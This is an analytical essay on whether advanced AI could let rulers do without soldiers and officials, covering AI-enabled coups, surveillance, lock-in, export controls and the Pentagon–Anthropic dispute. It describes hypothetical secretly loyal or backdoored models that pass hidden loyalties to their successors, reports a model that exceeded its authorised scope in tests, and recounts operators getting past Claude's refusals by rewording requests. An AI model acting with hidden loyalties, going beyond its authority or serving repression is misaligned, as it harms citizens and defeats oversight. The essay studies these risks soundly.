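In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The third official in line carried out the order, but the uproar helped turn Congress against Nixon, who resigned less than ten months later. A ruler can usually replace the first person who refuses, but each refusal delays him and shows other officials that they could refuse too.

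Soldiers can overthrow a dictator as well as refuse his orders, because an army strong enough to protect him from his people is also strong enough to remove him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own governments removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

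Some rulers deal with this by splitting their forces, so that a presidential guard, a party militia and the regular army watch one another. No single force can then easily seize the capital. But divided forces tend to fight badly against a foreign enemy, and the ruler has more commanders to keep happy.

Rulers also need money, and most of it comes from other people's work. A government that depends on taxes loses income when workers strike, flee the country or die, so it has some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content even if it doesn't care about them.

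### When soldiers stop obeying

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. The researchers also recorded whether the security forces defected, counting only large-scale breakdowns in obedience.

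Such defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. In a statistical model of 94 nonviolent campaigns, defections were associated with 46 times higher odds of success, which is different from a 46 times higher chance. For example, if one campaign succeeds for every two that fail without defections, the chance of success is 33 per cent. With odds 46 times higher, 23 campaigns would succeed for every one that fails, a 96 per cent chance. The estimate is probably very imprecise because the model covers so few campaigns, but the association is clearly strong.

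It is less clear how often defections cause a campaign to win. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only once and counted defections up to its end, so their data can't show whether soldiers brought a government down or switched sides because it was already falling. They say their design can't establish causality.

Both seem to have happened in the Philippines, one of their case studies. In February 1986 the defence minister and a senior general broke with President Ferdinand Marcos. Civilians surrounded the rebels' camps to protect them, tank crews would not drive through the crowd, and helicopter pilots sent to attack the rebels landed and joined them. Marcos fled within days. The first defections encouraged the crowd, which in turn encouraged more soldiers to defect. Soldiers seem to have something like protest thresholds too, since an officer who would never rebel alone may do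 so once half the garrison has.

Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defection by the security forces. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and officials may change sides instead, as they did in many of the revolutions of 1989. Perfectly loyal soldiers would therefore not protect a ruler from every kind of uprising. Stephan and Chenoweth's study leaves out campaigns that the police crushed early, which they consider its main limitation. Those are the campaigns that surveillance is most likely to stop.

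### Would surveillance keep soldiers loyal?

A ruler might reduce defections by watching soldiers rather than replacing them. Officers planning a coup have to find out who would join them, and they can't do that safely if someone is reading their messages and tracking their phones. Hanson (2021) argues in *Will tech help totalitarians?* that governments fall when enough people with potential military power coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore has to stop people from telling one another that they are inclined to rebel, and it has to watch the officials who run this system even more closely than it watches the public.

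Many soldiers defect when ordered to shoot at a crowd. Digital control could also make that order unnecessary by helping the police break up protests while they are still small. If a large crowd does form, an internet blackout may keep soldiers in one city from learning that soldiers in another have refused to fire.

The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Governments do screen their own personnel, and the Iranian organisation that used Claude to profile citizens also vetted candidates for official posts. Iran's forces kept shooting in January 2026, while some of Madagascar's had changed sides three months earlier, but money, ideology and fear of revenge also gave Iran's Revolutionary Guards reasons to stay loyal. If digital repression made armies much more loyal, we would expect dictatorships to become safer after increasing it, but Frantz and colleagues found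 no clear sign that they did.

Plotters are also rare, which makes them as hard to pick out as organisers of protests. Suppose 20 of an army's 10,000 officers are plotting, and a system catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 18 plotters and about 100 loyal officers. A ruler who dismisses all of them loses many experienced officers, and those who remain learn that loyalty didn't protect their colleagues.

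### The argument for AI-enabled coups

Even with surveillance, a ruler would still need human soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove that need. It warns that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

The argument is about AI that doesn't exist yet. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mean systems that beat the best human experts at things like designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can operate robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. They say many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible that such systems will exist within five or ten years.

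Their first premise is that such AI could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate now limits a ruler. Robots would do the work of soldiers, and software would do the work of officials. Strikes would lose their effect because machines could take over the strikers' jobs. After a coup, the leader could replace the allies who helped him, so he would have no reason to keep his promises to them.

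The second premise is that AI could be loyal to a few people. This could happen openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a military threat rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots follow his illegal orders.

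It could also happen in secret. The chief executive of an AI company who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems might tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until one of them ran the army's robots. Researchers have already trained models that hide their real aims until they can act on them, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe today's trained deception as basic and easy to discover. Making a model misbehave when it sees a rare trigger phrase is also much easier than making it pursue somebody's interests intelligently in unforeseen situations.

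The third premise is that a few people might have sole access to the most capable AI. Only a handful of organisations build it, and if AI takes over AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of the others. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system. People with sole access to these copies might use them to hack into an army's machines, or to design and build their own drones in secret. They could build the drones even if the army had never adopted AI.

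A coup wouldn't require robots to replace every soldier. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other forces didn't intervene. Someone with enough robots to hold the capital might only need the rest of the army to hesitate.

AI could also make a ruler's income depend less on his people. About half of the world's output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If machines did most of that work, a government could fund itself by taxing the companies that owned the machines. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought warns that AI could have the same effect in countries without oil.

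The table separates what people had observed by October 2026 from what the argument forecasts.

| Part of the argument | Observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces officials | AI does some work of analysts, translators and engineers | AI runs whole ministries |
| AI replaces soldiers and police | Military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law | Robots patrol, fight and make arrests by themselves |
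| AI is loyal to a few people | Models follow most instructions, refuse some and sometimes exceed their authority | Armies of robots put one person's orders above the law |
| A few people have sole access | A handful of organisations build the most capable models | One project is far ahead of every other |

### Arrests, patrols and repairs

Drones can watch, threaten or kill people, but they can't search a flat, arrest a suspect or keep her in prison. A ruler whose enforcers were all drones would often have to choose between ignoring an opponent and killing her. He would lose most of the milder forms of targeted repression, such as warning visits and short detentions, which are useful because they attract little attention.

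General-purpose robots might eventually do these jobs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. For 1,800 hours, roughly what an American worker does in a year, that is $32,400 now and less than $1,800 with mass production. Many dictatorships pay their conscripts far less than $32,400 a year, so robots would be an expensive way to guard a street even if they could already do it well. But almost any government would be tempted by robots that cost less than $1,800 a year to operate.

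However, a ruler may need robots only for the shooting. A policeman who would never fire into a crowd may be willing to check identity cards, so the ruler could keep human enforcers for routine work and stop relying on them when they are most likely to refuse. He would need far fewer machines, and much less capable ones, than if he replaced the police. This seems to me the most worrying version of the first premise. But it assumes that the police would keep checking identity cards after watching machines shoot their neighbours, and some might not.

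A ruler who relies on machines still needs people to supply parts, fix motors and keep data centres running, at least until other machines can do all the maintenance. Suppose he replaces 100,000 soldiers, each paid $5,000 a year, with robots maintained by 500 engineers. If the robots cost nothing, he could pay each engineer $1 million a year from the same budget. He could also watch 500 people much more closely than 100,000. But a strike by 50 engineers might put half his army out of action, whereas losing 50 soldiers would have made little difference.

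Needing only a few enforcers would be a large step toward ruling alone, though still well short of it. Targeted benefits would become a far more practical way to keep enforcers loyal, because there would be so few of them to reward.

### Would the machines obey?

OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. So a leading developer with a commercial incentive to release the model couldn't yet get it to keep reliably to its limits.

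A model like that would be dangerous for a dictator to rely on for protection. If he told it to watch one general, it might break into every general's accounts and provoke the mutiny he was trying to prevent. But this unreliability doesn't protect the public the way a soldier's conscience does. A soldier who disobeys an order to shoot usually does less harm than his commander wanted, while a machine that goes beyond its orders could easily do more.

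Developers also train models to refuse some harmful requests, which is closer to conscience. So far this hasn't done much to stop determined users. When Claude refused to help operators smear a Malaysian politician, they reworded their requests and carried on. AI systems also usually have less information about their situation than a person on the spot would, which Forethought notes makes them easier to fool. A soldier can often see that the "terrorists" in front of him are students, but a machine might accept its commander's description, particularly if he also controlled its other sources of information.

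Identical machines would also fail together. Suppose that 10,000 human soldiers each have a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, and that they decide independently. About 500 will refuse, leaving the ruler with 9,500. If he instead has 10,000 robots running the same model, and the model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, then there is a 5 per cent chance that all the robots refuse, and otherwise they all obey. If he gives 14 such orders, and the model's responses are independent of one another, the chance that he loses his whole army at least once is just over 50 per cent.

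Human soldiers don't decide independently, as the Philippines showed, but a mutiny takes time to spread, and a ruler can sometimes use that time to shoot the ringleaders or make concessions. A fault in a shared model, or a hacker who breaks into it, could affect every robot at once. The ruler could reduce this risk by using several models, but would then have to deal with several suppliers.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that their argument doesn't depend on whether developers learn to control AI. If developers succeed, someone can make AI loyal to himself. If they fail without noticing, he may still attempt a coup with AI that only seems loyal, and hold power until the AI takes it from him. Only obviously unreliable AI would deter him. Present models are probably unreliable enough to deter a cautious ruler from giving them control of his army, but one who expects to lose a war or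 face imminent mass protests may be less cautious.

### Who would control the machines?

A dictator who replaced his generals with AI would have to trust whoever could change its instructions. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to insert secret loyalties, which should alarm a dictator at least as much as it alarms people in a democracy. An engineer with access to the model might not have to persuade anyone to help overthrow him, whereas a general has to persuade other officers, any of whom might report the plot.

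Few dictators could check for themselves whether a model was secretly loyal to somebody else. They would need experts to inspect it, and if one project was far ahead, the only people who understood its models well enough might work for that project. Using another AI to inspect the model wouldn't help much if the same people had built that AI.

Forethought recommends several safeguards to democracies, and some of them would suit a dictator equally well. An army could buy its machines from several suppliers, so that no one supplier's machines could seize the capital. Dictators have long set the presidential guard against the army for the same reason. A project could also divide the work of building a model among separate teams and record a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places. Anyone could then detect later tampering, but not a loyalty that somebody had trained into the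 model before it was finished.

Another safeguard is to require several people to approve any large military order. A dictator would like this one much less, because those people could refuse him, which is what he wanted to avoid by using machines. If he keeps sole control, he is safe from his colleagues but vulnerable to anyone who steals his password or tampers with the system that recognises him.

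These problems mostly disappear if the ruler built the AI. The head of an AI company who seized power with his own systems wouldn't need to trust a supplier, and if AI had already replaced his staff, he would have few engineers to fear. So I find the argument more convincing for a future head of an AI project than for most of today's dictators, who would be buying machines they couldn't inspect from people they had no good reason to trust.

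### Would the ruler know what was going on?

Rulers rely on officials to report information as well as to pass on orders. Officials often lie to dictators, as Stalin's did, and an AI might seem a better source because it has no career or family to fear for. A ruler could privately ask it which of his policies were failing.

Henry Farrell, Abe Newman and Jeremy Wallace expect nearly the opposite. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), they argue that AI could feed an authoritarian ruler's beliefs back to him in a form that looks objective. Suppose he is convinced that a province is content. Its officials record few complaints, because complaints would damage their careers. A model trained on those records would classify the province as content, strengthening his belief and making it even riskier for officials to record a complaint next year.

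Their argument is strongest where the AI learns from what frightened people write down. The Chinese contractor who had Claude put scare quotes around "human rights violations" shows that the danger is real even with a capable model, since somebody had decided in advance what the briefings would say. The argument is weaker where a ruler can measure something directly. An official can report a harvest that never happened, but he would find it harder to fake satellite photographs of the fields. The systems that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have in mind would be better than any human adviser at noticing when records and photographs did not match.

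Even a ruler whose cameras cover every street in the country may have no idea how many residents would join a revolt if people hide what they think. He could also choose to ignore bad news. If he has dismissed every minister who brought it to him, he may well ask his engineers to change the AI so that it stops reporting it.

A misinformed ruler can stay in power. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, and the state kept taking grain from starving villages. Tens of millions of people died, but Mao Zedong remained chairman of the Communist Party until his death in 1976. He could have fallen if his mistakes had turned enough soldiers and officials against him. A ruler with obedient machines would have even less to fear from mistakes on that scale, so bad information might make rule by AI much crueller without reliably ending it.

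### How long could such rule last?

Totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by historical standards. Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether this was inherent or just luck, because if it was luck, future totalitarians could learn to avoid their predecessors' mistakes. In his view, free countries worsen the succession problem that ended totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China. To avoid falling behind, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn can destroy their faith in the regime.

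A world government would have no other states outside it. On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. He acknowledged that this involved guesswork. Nobody has ever observed a world government of any kind, so his estimate shows how seriously he takes the danger but is very weak evidence of how large it is.

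Frantz and colleagues found that ordinary dictatorships have about a 3.7 per cent risk of collapse each year. At that rate, a regime has an even chance of lasting about 18 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand, it would need to cut its yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent, roughly a fiftieth of the usual level. Better surveillance alone seems very unlikely to achieve that.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can, could free rulers from depending on soldiers and officials. People die, forget things, change their minds and pass on their beliefs imperfectly, but a computer can copy a set of goals exactly, keep the copies in different places and correct any that have changed. If AI systems with these goals ran a government and its army,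 there would be no human officials to lose faith and no heirs to start reforms. The three authors think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

This would remove the succession problem, because an AI reset to its original goals every night would never become a reformer like Gorbachev. A living founder could change his mind and give the AI new goals. After his death, it would have to apply his instructions to situations he had never imagined, and following them literally might produce a government he wouldn't have recognised.

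Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such stability would be technically possible, but don't claim that it is likely. They assume an institution powerful enough to defend itself against everyone else, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up. Forethought describes a less peaceful way to gain such power. Very fast progress in AI might give one country overwhelming superiority, so that whoever seized power there could then dominate the rest of the world.

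Today that country would most likely be the United States, or possibly China in future. Even if the dictator of a smaller country replaced his whole army with machines, his neighbours could still invade, and he would probably buy his chips and spare parts from abroad.

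## Can anyone keep these tools from repressive governments?

A ruler who buys cameras, chips and software abroad depends on sellers who could refuse. Governments can also ban exports, and AI companies can close customers' accounts. These measures may keep a tool from the police permanently, or only until they find another seller. Even a permanent loss would reduce repression only if the police had no other way of doing the same job.

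### Cameras and network equipment

Geedge Networks, whose researchers tried to profile future dissenters, had already exported its ordinary network equipment to Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan, letting those governments monitor mobile networks on a mass scale, Business Standard reports. The equipment can also flag people who try to get around the censors.

Pakistan first built its web-monitoring system with equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and replaced it with Geedge's in 2023, Amnesty International reported in 2025. In 2024 the United States put Sandvine on a trade blacklist over sales to Egypt, then removed it after the company promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries, so pressure can change what a company does. Pakistan switched before the blacklisting, so its case doesn't show whether such measures work, but it shows that a government losing a Western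 supplier can find a Chinese one.

Iran has bought these tools from both China and Russia. The free-speech organisation Article 19 found that Iran's internet controls rely heavily on Chinese technology, and Le Monde and Forbidden Stories found that Iran had acquired FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system. Global Voices, which summarises both investigations, adds that up to 80 per cent of the cameras used in Russia in 2024 were made in China and sold under Russian brands. China could therefore do more than any Western government to keep cameras from the Moscow police, but it is unlikely to try, because it has promoted exports of digital infrastructure since 2017 through its Digital Silk Road programme.

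Several of the best-known sellers of commercial spyware, software that secretly takes control of a phone, are based in democracies. This might give democracies more influence over spyware, but they also buy it. Privacy International includes Poland, Greece and the US immigration agency among its examples of authoritarian uses of spyware, alongside Egypt and Saudi Arabia. About 100 countries had obtained commercial spyware by April 2026, according to a British assessment that HEAL Security reports second-hand.

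None of these cases shows a government repressing fewer people because a supplier turned it down.

### Chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to withhold than cameras because very few companies can make them. The United States began restricting their sale to China in 2022. US officials told reporters that Geedge has enough chips for its current products, but the most ambitious version of its predictive system would probably need more advanced ones than China can acquire. Officials have an interest in saying that their policy works, but the company's own files also record a shortage in 2024.

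A shortage of chips hampers surveillance of phone calls and video much more than surveillance of text. Suppose the police intercept 100 million text messages a day, each 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and a server with eight chips can read 10,000 tokens a second. Six servers, with 48 chips in total, could read every message. If the police also analysed phone calls and video, and this took a thousand times as much computing, they would need about 46,000 chips. These figures are invented, but US officials also expect Geedge to reach the limits of China's computing power sooner if it tries to analyse intercepted calls or surveillance video.

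The US government has since relaxed the controls. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. US officials had previously refused such sales by default, but under a rule published in January 2026 they consider each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. For example, shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number Nvidia ships to American customers, and an independent tester in the United States has to check the chips.

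In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips, was also restricting imports, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

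The US still bars sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, but Chinese developers may have used some anyway. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. A company can also use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from doing this, and the president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said it "sets everyone back in China". His reaction suggests Chinese companies were relying on this remote access.

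The Geedge case is probably the best evidence that withholding technology has delayed a tool of repression. But it isn't evidence that repression decreased, because the chip shortage delayed a system that nobody is known to have deployed and that might not have worked. The shortage didn't affect the filtering equipment that Geedge sells abroad.

Police can also use models that others have trained. Experts and officials told reporters that China's public security bureaus have been racing to use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for predictive policing. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so a bureau can run one with far fewer chips than it would need to train its own.

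### Closing the account

Anthropic banned every account it linked to the surveillance operations in its September 2026 report. It caught one operation early. In June, someone working for, or on behalf of, a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace was using Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, politics and demographic group. The person had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. Journalists had reported that S2T's product could use such accounts to infiltrate private chat groups and then break into members' devices. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had reached that stage with real targets before the ban.

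This is the strongest case for bans by AI companies, since it may have spared some people from having their phones hacked. However, the journalists had described S2T's product in 2023, so the company could probably keep selling something similar without Claude.

In other cases Claude had already done much of the work before Anthropic stepped in. It refused to write a weekly "stability maintenance" report for one Chinese user, then helped after the user rephrased the request. In a related case it helped across many sessions without any intervention. Some refusals held. The operator recruiting informers in Syria couldn't get Claude to help with covert interrogation or create fake personas on a large scale.

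Mali's intelligence service lost very little when Anthropic closed the consultant's account. Its surveillance platform could keep operating because it runs on local models on the service's own premises, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. A ban while the consultant was still writing the software might have hindered the service more. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that other operators have switched to open-source models when the company's safeguards got in their way.

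In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A ban may therefore set an intelligence service back by about four months if it needs the newest model, or not at all if last year's model is good enough for writing dossiers. Developers also cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. Chinese developers build the Communist Party's censorship into their models, but Global Voices points out that anyone can modify the published files.

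Bans also make surveillance harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic knew about these operations only because the operators sent their requests to its servers. If a secret police force moves to a model on its own machines, outsiders may never learn how it uses the model. The number of cases AI companies report could therefore fall while surveillance grows, though that isn't a good reason to keep serving the police force.

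Anthropic's cases show that bans can interrupt people's work and make some of them switch models, but not that any government ended up watching fewer people.

### Bans with exceptions

Governments that face courts and elections can buy most of the same tools, so restraint has to come mainly from their own laws. The European Union's AI Act contains some of the broadest bans. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. It also bans systems that build databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras, and those that infer people's political opinions from biometric data, such as a person's face.

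The EU's AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use beforehand. The Act doesn't cover national security or the armed forces, and it doesn't stop European companies from selling banned systems abroad.

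The Act is also much more lenient towards police who identify a face from a recording. This leaves a large gap in protesters' protection, because police can wait until a rally is over to identify people, as Moscow's police did with Yevgeny Yesenov.

In 2025, a new Hungarian law allowed police to use facial recognition to identify anyone who took part in a Pride event, with fines for participants and up to a year in jail for organisers, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Facial recognition the latest weapon against civil society*. Attending a banned march is far less serious than the crimes for which the AI Act allows live identification, but the Act doesn't completely forbid police to compare photographs afterwards. Tens of thousands of people marched through Budapest that June anyway, and the police then announced that they would not penalise them. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers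 more than the AI Act did.

Britain has left the EU and has no specific law on facial recognition. When police planned to use it live at protests on 16 May 2026, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected in its *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026) that Parliament had never explicitly authorised the technology. In India, police scanned crowds at mass youth protests from vans with 360-degree cameras. Activists in two court cases are now asking judges to declare this unconstitutional and order the police to destroy the data, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12*. Even if the activists win, the police will have had the data during the protests.

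### One system out of six

Courts and elections haven't kept these tools out of democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found many of the same features under different kinds of government, such as linked databases, gaps in the law and safeguards that users could ignore.

One of these systems is a network of number-plate cameras that the American company Flock Safety has deployed in more than 6,000 cities. Police have to record why they search its data, but investigators found that officers often gave reasons too vague for an auditor to check. Much of the data belongs to businesses and residents' associations, and informal sharing between private citizens and police lets federal agencies get around state laws.

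Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which looked for fraud in welfare applications. During testing, its developers found it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens, and the city dropped it after a series of bias audits. The Israeli army may also have stopped using Lavender, which identified people in Gaza as military targets, partly because of international pressure, but nobody has confirmed this. The other four systems are still expanding.

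SlimmeCheck is good evidence that outside scrutiny can get rid of a tool, but it was a welfare system whose developers tested it openly. A police force that scans protests has more reason to hide its mistakes.

The researchers looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left the features that might prevent them for later work, so their comparison can't show that democracies use such systems as harshly as dictatorships do. Two countries could both link passport records to street cameras and use the combined system very differently. By 2022 the Russian authorities had used Sfera, the Moscow Metro's face-payment system, to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some former protesters also said police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before anyone had planned a protest.

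Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence agencies, much as the EU's AI Act exempts national security. The wording of an exemption may matter less than whether a detained protester can get an independent judge to review how the police used it. That is a reason to expect legal limits to work better in democracies, but none of these cases measures how much repression those limits have prevented.

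### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department didn't want a contractor deciding what the armed forces could do with a product. President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, which meant the government could stop its contractors from using Claude.

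Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government's case contradictory because, days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to provide its technology. But Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

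On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security tasks, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain* (2026). The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A dictator who bought robot soldiers would have a similar worry, that whoever trained them might alter them so that they would not follow his orders.

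Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

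There is no evidence that Anthropic's refusal has prevented any surveillance. The Pentagon can look for a more willing supplier, just as Nixon found an official who would fire the Watergate prosecutor. Anthropic was at least able to sue the government and won one of its two cases, which a company under a dictatorship could hardly expect to do.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomes the California ruling. But he argues that people's protection from surveillance shouldn't depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company, and he wants Congress to set the limits. A law could bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, whereas Anthropic can only restrict what the Pentagon does with Claude.
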